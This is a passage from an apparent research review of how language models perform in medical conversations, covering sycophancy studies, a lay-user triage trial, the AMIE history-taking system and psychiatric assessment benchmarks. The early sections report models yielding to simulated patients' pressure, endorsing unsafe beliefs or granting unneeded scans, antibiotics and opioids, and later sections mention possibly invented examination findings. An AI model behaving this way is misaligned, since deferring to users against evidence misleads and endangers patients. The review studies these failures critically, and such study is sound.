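Early failures also tended to persist. Li and colleagues continued 189 failed conversations with a simulated patient, and the models rarely corrected themselves. In *ThReadMed-QA*, models were 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely to give a wrong reply if they had already given one, though some of that increase could reflect harder threads.

### Remedies, and newer models

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to be sycophantic. Joy and Farhan (2026) tested this in *MedPRESS* on 20 models, using 600 scripts in which a patient argues over five messages for something unsafe, such as ignoring a warning symptom. The instruction reduced the share of replies that agreed with the unsafe belief from 58.0% to 43.9%, and the share of conversations with at least one such reply from 92.9% to 77.8%. Its main effect was to delay the first unsafe reply, by less than one turn on average.

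In the same study, step-by-step reasoning helped OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B keep its correct answer for nearly two more turns but made Microsoft's small Phi-4-Mini give it up sooner.

Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the prompt, as a system that searches a medical reference would. This reduced the models' endorsements of the false claim from 3.73% to 1.34% when the claim came with the original question, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when it came after the model had answered.

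More specific instructions prevent more failures but also lead to more unnecessary corrections. When Li and colleagues told the models which four mistakes to avoid, GPT-4's failures dropped from 30 to 1. On 352 ordinary dialogues with nothing to correct, however, its unnecessary corrections rose from 3 to 45, and those of DeepSeek's chat model rose from 0 to 58. GPT-5 changed less, with failures falling from 3 to 1 and unnecessary corrections rising from 1 to 6. Patients who are repeatedly challenged on an accurate account may stop volunteering details, which would make the history worse.

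*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the relevant clinical guideline and had a simulated patient press them for unneeded care over ten exchanges. The patient wanted a head scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. Two models never gave in across 75 conversations each, while others gave in every time. Appeals to fear, anecdotes and cited studies succeeded at similar rates, between 35% and 39%. The models gave in most often on the scan (44.0%) and least often on the opioids (27.2%), possibly because the harm from a scan is less obvious.

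The most recent figures, from Manoranjan and colleagues, include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two popular assistants as of October 2026. With thinking modes off, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a patient's close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with 32.1% across all nine models. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted one 2.8% of the time. Both still lost about 12 points of accuracy on the licensing-exam cases. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. Counting only agreement with the patient would have missed more than half of those changes.

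## Members of the public using chatbots, and a system built to take histories

In nearly all the conversation experiments so far, a script or a second language model played the patient, and the researchers scored the tested model's diagnosis. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache at home also has to read the reply and decide whether to call an ambulance, wait for the family doctor or go to bed. A trial at the University of Oxford measured how well people do this.

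### Ten scenarios and four groups

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a study of 1,298 British adults recruited online between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten short scenarios and answered as if the events were happening to them. The conditions ranged from a common cold and hay fever to gallstones, a clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best next step for each. The scenarios also included details of the person's life that had nothing to do with the illness, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

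The first question asked which service the participant needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. The second asked for every medical condition that had influenced the choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it named any one of them.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. For most of them, this was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

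| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best next step | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

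The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, roughly 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that doctors call red flags.

The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right service. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency of the situation. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so accuracy had less room to fall when participants used them. Bean and colleagues' summary for the public concludes that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming the condition, but not for choosing a service.

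### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone and in about 69% of their conversations with participants. This drop of about 26 points is similar to those that other researchers measured with simulated patients. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition even less often, at a rate at least 34 points below that of the conversations.

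To see how the first loss happened, the researchers closely read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three details point towards gallstones, and a doctor would have asked about them.

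The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Two others built their replies around a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

In the most serious example, two participants described the brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar messages, each mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. One important difference was that only the participant advised to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly.

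Sudden onset is the classic sign of this kind of bleed, so it should affect the advice. But the first message was alarming enough without it, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. GPT-4o could have replied with a question about how quickly the pain had started, but it gave reassuring advice to someone who had no way of knowing that this detail mattered.

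The second loss happened after the models had suggested the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out correct suggestions than someone choosing from the model's list at random.

Some participants explained their choices by the impression the model gave, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One withheld a fact to test the model's suggestions against it. A few handled errors well. In a kidney stone scenario, for example, Llama 3 initially misread the symptoms, and the participant steered it back to the right answer.

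Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had named fewer relevant conditions.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. One match was enough, so a longer list was more likely to succeed, and a model answering alone may well list more conditions than the average of 1.33 that participants gave. The participants were also healthy people who were paid £2.25 and had only a page of text to consult. A person in real pain has more reason to read the reply carefully and can answer questions that no scenario covers, but may also be frightened or confused. The trial can't show which of these effects is stronger.

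### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

The researchers then checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They compared each model's score on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions with its users' results. Sometimes a model scored above 80% on the questions for a condition, but its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Across scenarios, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results.

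The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and the two questions, and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult one of the three models. They adapted the prompt from Johri and colleagues' CRAFT-MD experiment, so the simulated patient was similar to those in many of the studies in earlier sections. They ran 300 conversations, ten for each pairing of model and scenario.

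The simulated users did much better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right service in 57.3%. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real participants given the same pairing disagreed with one another.

A simulation that was too optimistic could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that would cause trouble. Bean and colleagues tested this with a regression. A coefficient of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too, and 0 would mean no relationship. For the choice of service, the coefficients were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. The uncertainty is large (up to ±0.51) because there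 were only ten scenarios per model, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but there is no evidence of a strong one.

This result weakens the evidence from simulated patients, but not all of it equally. In studies such as *MedRoundsQA* and *Hx2Dx*, the simulated patient only answers questions, and the score depends on the interviewing model's diagnosis. Bean and colleagues' simulated users also had to weigh the advice and decide what to do. GPT-4o can hardly do that as a layperson would, because instructions don't remove its medical knowledge. Part of the mismatch therefore concerns a step that the diagnostic studies don't include.

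A simulated patient, unlike a real one, can draw on its whole record. Simulation is safest for comparing models on the same simulated patients, such as when several models diagnose from the same transcript, because the patient's unrealistic behaviour is the same for all of them. It is least safe for measuring absolute accuracy, because the figures probably overstate how well the same models would do with real people who describe themselves less clearly.

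*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "preformulation gap", the difference between the ready-made cases in most tests and what a patient types.

### A system trained to interview

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is the best-known attempt to build a model that takes patient histories itself. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, 2025) built it by further training PaLM 2, a general model from 2023, on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and about 89,000 transcripts of real American consultations.

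Real transcripts are full of interruptions and cover a limited range of diseases, so the team also generated practice conversations. AMIE played every part in them:

1. It searched the web for facts about a disease and wrote a patient scenario from them.
2. Separate copies then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over.
3. Another copy, which knew the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance.
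4. The doctor tried again with the same patient from the beginning, using the criticism, and did so twice.

The team discarded conversations in which the doctor missed the diagnosis, trained AMIE on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model. Each round produced 11,686 conversations covering 5,230 conditions.

AMIE also works through three steps before each reply. It first summarises what the patient has and hasn't reported, updates its list of possible diagnoses and notes what information is missing. It then drafts a reply with questions aimed at the missing information. Finally, it checks the draft for mistakes about the patient and unnecessary repetition. The list of possible diagnoses guides the questions, and AMIE presents it to the patient only when it is confident enough. The chatbots in the Oxford trial most obviously lacked this behaviour.

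Tu and colleagues tested AMIE with patient actors, who are trained to play a patient from a script, as in medical school examinations. Twenty actors in Canada and India performed 159 scenarios. An actor played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. Conversations lasted at most 20 minutes. AMIE and the physicians then each wrote a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses, and three specialists judged every list without knowing who had written it.

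AMIE's lists of diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the physicians' at every length, from the first diagnosis alone to the first ten. The physicians listed only 5.4 diagnoses on average, which put them at a disadvantage in the longer comparisons but not in the first. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors on 25 of 26. The specialists' other two measures showed no significant difference. One was the absence of made-up statements, so there is no evidence that AMIE invented more or less than the physicians did.

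Tu and colleagues then had AMIE diagnose from the physicians' conversations instead of its own, to find the source of its advantage. AMIE was about equally accurate with both, and more accurate than the physicians had been. By this test, AMIE was about as good as a physician at obtaining the facts and better at interpreting them. An automated grader scored this comparison, but its results broadly agreed with the specialists'.

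The setting favoured AMIE, because the physicians rarely consult by live text chat and could not see or hear the patient. AMIE's replies were also much longer, which may have made them seem more thoughtful and caring. The scenarios left out psychiatry and children, and only about ten described someone with no new illness, although much of a family doctor's work is ruling illness out. In a separate simulation, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate for patients with poor English. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* later extended the method to three visits per scenario, again with actors.

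### One hundred patients in Boston

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025. The patients had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient exchanged typed messages with AMIE while a physician watched the screen, ready to intervene. AMIE took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

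One hundred patients completed the conversation and 98 kept the appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched this diagnosis, exactly or very closely, in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). A match appeared among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and somewhere in its list in 90%.

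These figures may partly reflect AMIE's influence on the diagnoses it was compared with. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement, and the clinicians had usually received AMIE's suggestions before the visit. Clinicians returned 60 surveys, 44 of them from people who had read the material, and in more than half of those 44 the clinician thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for patients without a confirming test, which is consistent with such an influence, although those cases may also have been easier.

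Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the chart, and they also saw AMIE's transcript. The study was too small to show that AMIE matched the clinicians on diagnosis or safety.

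The physicians watching the conversations never had to stop one, but they interjected three times, twice to clarify symptoms or warning signs and once because AMIE had described a past operation as being in the future. The sample was favourable. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits in the period, and the study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants also had to have a computer and speak English as their primary language. The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without talking to AMIE.

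The study also provides some evidence on how well patient actors stand in for real patients. Real patients rated AMIE's conversation lower than the actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half of the patients, who unlike actors had private information to protect, thought that AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential.

AMIE's reasoning logs show that, in the conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, its list of possible diagnoses was usually accurate from the first turn and improved further. In the other conversations, more turns did not help. AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, so neither a doctor nor a patient could have used it to tell whether the diagnosis was right.

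### The same model with and without an interview

The Oxford trial and the AMIE studies differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to isolate a cause. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) came closer by varying only the model's instructions. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app described their real symptoms to a Google Gemini model, and the app randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. In the first version, the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. In the other four, the model interviewed the user, with either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions of its own choosing.

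Two weeks later the researchers asked people whether a clinician had given them a diagnosis, and 1,228 reported one. A panel of clinicians judged 517 of these cases. Accuracy meant that the reported diagnosis was among the model's first five suggestions. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one, and each was more accurate than it when compared separately. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance.

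One interviewing version that showed the user a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn also did better than the user-led version. Showing early guesses did not cancel the benefit of asking more questions, which is mildly reassuring given the studies of premature answers.

The clinicians on the panel also diagnosed from the same transcripts, and the model's odds of being right were about 2.6 times theirs. However, the clinicians had not asked the questions themselves and might have asked different ones. The reference diagnoses came from users' reports, which may be out of date or garbled, and only 9% of users reported a diagnosis.

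*SymptomAI* attributes the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from laypeople. That describes the first loss, but more than half of the drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. An interview can recover symptoms that people forget to mention, but *SymptomAI* did not test whether it also helps them believe the right suggestion, because it scored the model's list and not what users concluded from it.

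In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked users about preparation rather than diagnosis. They randomly assigned American adults with an upcoming appointment to a plain chatbot or to one that gathered the background, explained what to expect, answered questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote a summary, in a set order. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among people who returned the survey, 73.8% of those with the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those with the plain one. Clinicians judged 67.2% of the structured sessions comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones.

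Patients' ratings of how ready they felt did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of how thorough the conversations were. The trial did not measure diagnosis, and the analysis covered only 802 of the 5,960 people randomised, because most never started a conversation or did not discuss their health. Like the Oxford survey, the trial still suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot has helped.

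### What could explain the difference

| Study | Who led the conversation | Who took part | Whose answer counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | The participant | Paid volunteers with a scenario | The participant's |
| Tu and colleagues | AMIE | Patient actors | AMIE's |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AMIE | Patients with an appointment | AMIE's |
| Breda and colleagues | The user in one group, the model in four | App users with symptoms | The model's |

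What each study scored, shown in the last column, probably explains much of the contrast. If Bean and colleagues had scored the models' suggestions, as the other three studies did, the result would have been about 69% instead of under 34.5%. That is much closer to the 75% AMIE achieved within three suggestions in Boston, although the patients and scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison. None of the AMIE studies measured what patients believed afterwards or whether they would have gone to the right place for care. In Boston, every patient already had an appointment.

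Specialised training seems to matter less than it did. The 2025 version of AMIE needed a great deal of it, but the Boston version ran on Gemini 2.5 with no further medical training. It relied on instructions, a fixed sequence of phases, and a running record of the patient's details and what was still missing. *SymptomAI* likewise got its gains from instructions alone. Current general models can apparently conduct a reasonable interview if the software is set up to make them do so, but most consumer chatbots leave the user to direct the conversation.

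The interface probably explains some of AMIE's lead over the physicians. The lead was clear when both had to type, and it disappeared in Boston, where the clinicians saw patients in their usual way. The Boston clinicians also had more information, so the change can't be attributed to the interface alone.

Patients' motivation is harder to assess. *SymptomAI*'s users did worse when they had to lead the conversation, even though they were unpaid and had real symptoms, and people with real symptoms presumably try harder than volunteers with a script.

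GPT-4o and Llama 3 are now old, but their age can't be the whole explanation, because the first AMIE used an even older base model. Better models should reduce the first loss by asking for missing facts unprompted. They may reduce the second less, because it depends on how people read a reply that mixes good and bad suggestions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

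Newer products working alone also have difficulty choosing the right service. OpenAI launched its health tool, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in 52% of the emergencies it advised a less urgent response than the patient needed. These included cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for which it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. No member of the public took part, so the test measured only the tool's own recommendations.

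The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford trial is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial that enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compared a 2025 DeepSeek model with an ordinary search engine, so it does not cover 2026 models. Unlike in Bean and colleagues' trial, participants first answered without help, so the researchers can count how many people the chatbot moved from a wrong answer to a right one and how many it moved from right to wrong.

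## Assessing a patient's mental state

The AMIE trials left out psychiatry. Typed chat is a bigger handicap there than in most of medicine because psychiatrists assess patients partly by how they look, move and sound.

### What typing removes

Clinicians collect the findings of a mental status examination by observing the patient and asking specific questions, according to AMBOSS's medical reference entry *Mental status examination*. A typed conversation allows almost none of that observation.

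| Part of the examination | What the clinician notes | What remains in a typed chat |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and behaviour | Dress, self-care, eye contact, restlessness or slowness | Only what the patient mentions |
| Speech | Pace, volume, pauses, whether the patient can be interrupted | Choice of words, length of replies |
| Mood and affect | Mood is the feeling the patient reports; affect is the emotion the clinician sees | Mood |
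| Thought | Whether ideas follow from one another; delusions, worries, suicidal thoughts | Most of it |
| Perception | Hallucinations, including signs such as turning towards a voice | Hallucinations the patient reports |
| Cognition | Alertness, orientation, attention, memory | Answers to test questions, possibly with help |
| Insight and judgement | Whether the patient recognises an illness and makes sensible decisions | Most of it, if the model asks |

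The 34-year-old woman from the start of this report might say, "I've hardly slept this week, but I'm fine." If she says it slowly, after a long pause, with her eyes on the floor, the clinician notes insomnia and a low affect, and doubts that she is fine. If she says it fast, while pacing the room and talking over the next question, the same words suggest a reduced need for sleep, pressured speech (fast talk that is hard to interrupt) and a raised mood, which are signs of mania. If she says it in an ordinary voice with a newborn on her lap, there may be nothing to note.

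The assessment also depends on insight, meaning whether the patient recognises that she is ill. Suppose she is talking fast, and the clinician asks whether her lack of sleep worries her. If she answers, "Yes, last time this happened I ended up in hospital", she recognises the illness and will probably accept treatment. If she answers, "Why would it? I've never felt better", she doesn't recognise it, and the clinician has to worry about what she might do in the next few days.

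A model in a typed chat could recover some of this by asking whether she feels tired, since people with insomnia usually do and people with mania usually don't. But if she has lost insight and can't describe herself accurately, she will type that everything is fine, and the model can't observe the manner that would suggest otherwise. A typed chat therefore loses the most information about patients whose own accounts are least reliable.

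### A virtual psychiatric hospital

*MentalHospital*, a benchmark from July 2026, simulates psychiatric patients and describes their manner in words. The patients are based on 1,193 anonymised Chinese psychiatric records from six medical centres, covering 76 disorders, and two psychiatrists checked each record. Each patient reply has a spoken part and, where relevant, a short description of behaviour, such as hesitation or defensiveness. The patient gives details of an event only when the doctor asks about it. The model playing the doctor interviews the patient, orders tests, writes a note, chooses from a list of diagnoses and plans treatment.

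One record describes a 24-year-old man with schizophrenia. He had quarrelled with classmates at university and come to believe that someone was watching him and meant him harm. The mental status section lists impaired attention, answers that did not fit the questions, a low voice and an expressionless face. A doctor who learned only the complaint would know that he feared being watched but would miss most of the evidence of disordered thinking.

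The software scores an interview by dividing the record into items. With each reply, the simulated patient lists the items that the reply disclosed or displayed, and the score is the share of items that came up at least once. GPT-5.5 brought out 85.4% of the items about the complaint but only 55.7% of those about mental status. The four other models in this comparison did far worse on both, and they also scored lower on mental status than on the complaint.

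| Model | Complaint items in the interview | Mental-status items in the interview | Mental-status items in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 55.7% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 23.1% | 43.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 17.8% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.4% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 40.7% | 10.5% | 6.7% |

The last column is odd because four of the models wrote notes containing more of the mental status than their interviews had brought out. This may be because the two scores use different methods. A patient who answers sensibly is evidently alert, but the simulated patient may not list "consciousness clear" as an item it displayed, while the software that checks the note will find the phrase there. Alternatively, the models may have added stock phrases such as "alert and oriented" without checking. Those would be invented findings, and the benchmark would reward them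 whenever they matched the record.

For the diagnosis, GPT-5.5 scored 49.9, medical trainees 72.6 and experts (psychiatrists and psychologists) 83.2. The score, nDCG, measures how well the doctor's ordered list of diagnoses matches the record's, not the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly. For a patient with one diagnosis, a list earns 100 if it ranks the right disorder first, 63 if second, 50 if third, and 0 if it omits the disorder. A model could therefore score 50 by ranking the right disorder first for half of its patients and omitting it for the rest, or by ranking it third for every patient.

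### How far to trust the benchmark

*MentalHospital* describes patients' behaviour in words, which removes the hardest part of observing it. In a clinic, a psychiatrist has to notice that a face is expressionless and decide that this is abnormal, but in the benchmark the text already provides this information. The researchers also tried digital humans with faces and voices, but found that their expressions and speech were not yet accurate enough for psychiatric assessment. Although the benchmark is easier than a real interview in this respect, GPT-5.5 still missed nearly half of the items.

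Other features make a perfect score impossible. When the researchers directly questioned 20 of the simulated patients, the patients disclosed 88.9% of the facts they should have. The records also include observations made over days on a ward, such as how a patient treats family members, which a single interview would rarely reveal.

The records also reflect local habits. In the young man's case, the hospital ran liver and kidney tests, a chest X-ray and recordings of his heart and brain activity, all with normal results. The benchmark counts such routine tests as the right ones to order. Experts scored 91.9% on this measure and GPT-5.5 23.0%. At least part of that difference probably comes from the experts knowing what hospitals like these order on admission.

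The instructions may also explain some of the gap on mental status, because they tell the model to collect "clinical history information" and never mention the mental status examination. The researchers conclude that models fail to recognise how important the examination is. That may be true, but a model that took the instructions literally would produce the same result. The finding still matters for anyone who sets up a general model with a short prompt, since a psychiatrist would do the examination without being reminded. Adding a line about the examination to the prompt might close part of the gap.

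Surprisingly, the experts scored lowest for empathy, at 1.22 out of 5. GPT-5.5 scored 1.50, and MedGemma 4B, which elicited the least about patients' mental status, scored highest, at 2.16. The raters were small language models trained on clinicians' judgements, and they read only the text. In one case, a patient reported anxiety and "strange sounds". GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like someone whispering in the patient's ear or came from outside, and the rater gave its interview 1 for empathy. Qwen3-14B said how frightening that must be, asked to hear more, and got 4. But GPT-5.5's interview covered 76% of the mental-status items in that case, compared with 12% for Qwen3-14B's.

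A psychiatrist who asks short, direct questions in person can show concern through voice and expression, which the transcript leaves out. The score therefore measures sympathetic wording, and it can't show that patients would find the models kinder. The diagnostic rigour score has a similar problem. QwQ-32B got 3.14 and the experts 2.54, although QwQ-32B's diagnoses scored 26.4 and the experts' 83.2. Writing out the argument in full evidently raises the rigour score whether or not the conclusion is right.

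### Scoring interviews that a clinician conducted

A model that scores a finished interview can't fail by leaving out a question, because a human has already asked them. *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues) used 541 recorded interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. In each, a trained research assistant went through the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which rates ten symptoms from 0 to 6 and adds up the scores. In the April 2026 version of the study, 25 open models produced their own ratings from the transcripts.

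The stronger models came fairly close. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B was off by an average of 0.74 points per symptom. Its total was off by an average of 3.8 points out of 60 when it rated the ten symptoms separately and the software added them up, and by 5.5 points when it gave a total directly from the whole transcript. Kebe and colleagues treat errors below 6 points as unlikely to change how a clinician interprets the score. Some patients' totals were further off than the 3.8-point average, and errors tended to be larger for people with more severe depression.

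Qwen2.5 72B's errors were smallest on reduced appetite (0.50) and suicidal thoughts (0.58), and largest on apparent sadness (0.94), reduced sleep (0.92) and inability to feel (0.89). Apparent sadness and inability to feel were also the hardest symptoms to rate in a statistical analysis across all the models. These rankings depend partly on how common each symptom was, because a guess near zero is usually close for symptoms that most patients don't have.

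Apparent sadness is the only item that rates what the interviewer sees. The interviewers asked patients what other people said about their appearance, but Kebe and colleagues argue that the answers can't replace seeing the face and posture. The results support this only modestly. Qwen2.5 72B's error on apparent sadness was 0.17 points higher, on a seven-step scale, than its error of 0.77 on reported sadness, which depends on the patient's own words. Its errors on inability to feel and reduced sleep, which require no sight, were almost as large as its error on apparent sadness.

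The average error has no direction, so it can't show whether the models rate patients as more or less ill than they are. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, the study of 101 people with cancer, reports the direction of the errors. The psychiatrists rated 39 items from 0 to 3 during each interview, with 2 or more meaning clinically significant. The models made their ratings from the transcripts in mid-2025. The paper reports agreement as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two raters give identical scores.

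| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the psychiatrists (ICC) | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| Disagreements about clinical significance, out of 3,931 ratings | 248 | 301 | 355 |
| Share in which the model rated the symptom higher | 57.3% | 70.1% | 63.4% |
| Share in which the transcript was too ambiguous to settle it | 39.1% | 29.2% | 33.2% |
| Severity rules misapplied: too high / too low | 35 / 41 | 76 / 13 | 81 / 13 |
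| Indirect cues misread: too high / too low | 9 / 23 | 25 / 44 | 17 / 71 |

All three models overrated symptoms more often than they underrated them, although they were instructed to give the lower score when the evidence was unclear. As a result, Claude and Gemini rated patients' overall symptom burden significantly higher than the psychiatrists did. The most common clear mistake was misjudging how often a symptom occurred, how long it lasted or how much it interfered with the patient's life.

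The pattern reversed when a patient only hinted at distress, and the models were more likely to miss it than to exaggerate it. Misses made up 71 of Gemini's 88 errors on these indirect cues. So a model can rate a plainly stated mild worry as significant and also miss serious distress in someone who plays it down. The second mistake is more dangerous, and an average that combines the two hides it.

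The study sorts errors by cause, not by symptom, so it offers no ranking to compare with the depression scale. It does identify one error specific to cancer care, confusing physical symptoms with psychological ones. Cancer treatment can cause tiredness and poor sleep, which are also symptoms of depression. The three models made only 30 errors of this kind in total, but they rated the symptom too high every time.

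### How well clinicians agree

A model can't be expected to agree with a clinician more closely than a second clinician would. In the cancer study, another psychiatrist re-rated 30 of the interviews without seeing the original scores, and the two sets of scores had an ICC of 0.911, not far above the models' 0.816 to 0.872. The comparison is rough because the 30 interviews included 15 chosen for high distress, and a wider spread of severity tends to raise the ICC. A psychiatrist also reviewed the disagreements between models and clinicians and judged that about a third could not be settled from what the patient had said, which limits how closely any rating based on the transcripts could match the clinicians' scores.

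Only one person rated each of Kebe and colleagues' interviews, so we can't tell from them whether an error of 0.74 points per symptom is larger than the usual difference between two trained raters or about the same. Before rating the interviews, the raters had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on separate practice material (kappa measures agreement beyond chance).

All these figures measure agreement between clinicians who judged the same material. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) points out that the questions an interviewer chooses determine what the patient reveals. Two clinicians who each interviewed the patient would therefore probably agree less. The reference diagnoses in *MentalHospital* come from one course of questioning per patient, so questioning by a different psychiatrist might have led to a somewhat different diagnosis.

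### Not asking, or misreading the answer

A model can misjudge a patient's mental state either by failing to elicit the evidence or by misinterpreting the evidence it has.

The interview scores in *MentalHospital* measure only whether a model elicits a finding, because an item counts as soon as the patient discloses or displays it, whether or not the model understands it. The 44% of mental-status items that GPT-5.5 missed therefore never came up in its interviews. The transcript studies measure only how well a model interprets an interview. Their models came fairly close to clinicians, although they were weaker than GPT-5.5. But they had help, because the cancer study gave them the passages that the psychiatrist had tagged for each symptom along with each transcript, and the depression study had them rate each symptom from the part of the interview about it.

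Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, studied interviewing and diagnosis as separate steps. They built one component that interviews a patient by typed chat and another that diagnoses from the transcript, and compared each with the same model given a plain instruction. They tested all four combinations on 53 simulated psychiatric patients. The table shows how often the first diagnosis matched the record.

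| Model | Plain interviewer and diagnoser | Only the interviewer improved | Only the diagnoser improved | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.6% | 83.0% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.2% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.2% | 71.7% | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3% | 64.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |

For three of the four models, most or all of the gain came from the better interview. Luna, which ran without step-by-step reasoning, gained more from the better diagnoser than from the better interview, so misinterpretation may matter more when a model has little room to reason. The differences amount to only a few patients, five in Terra's case, and the researchers used the same cases while developing the system.

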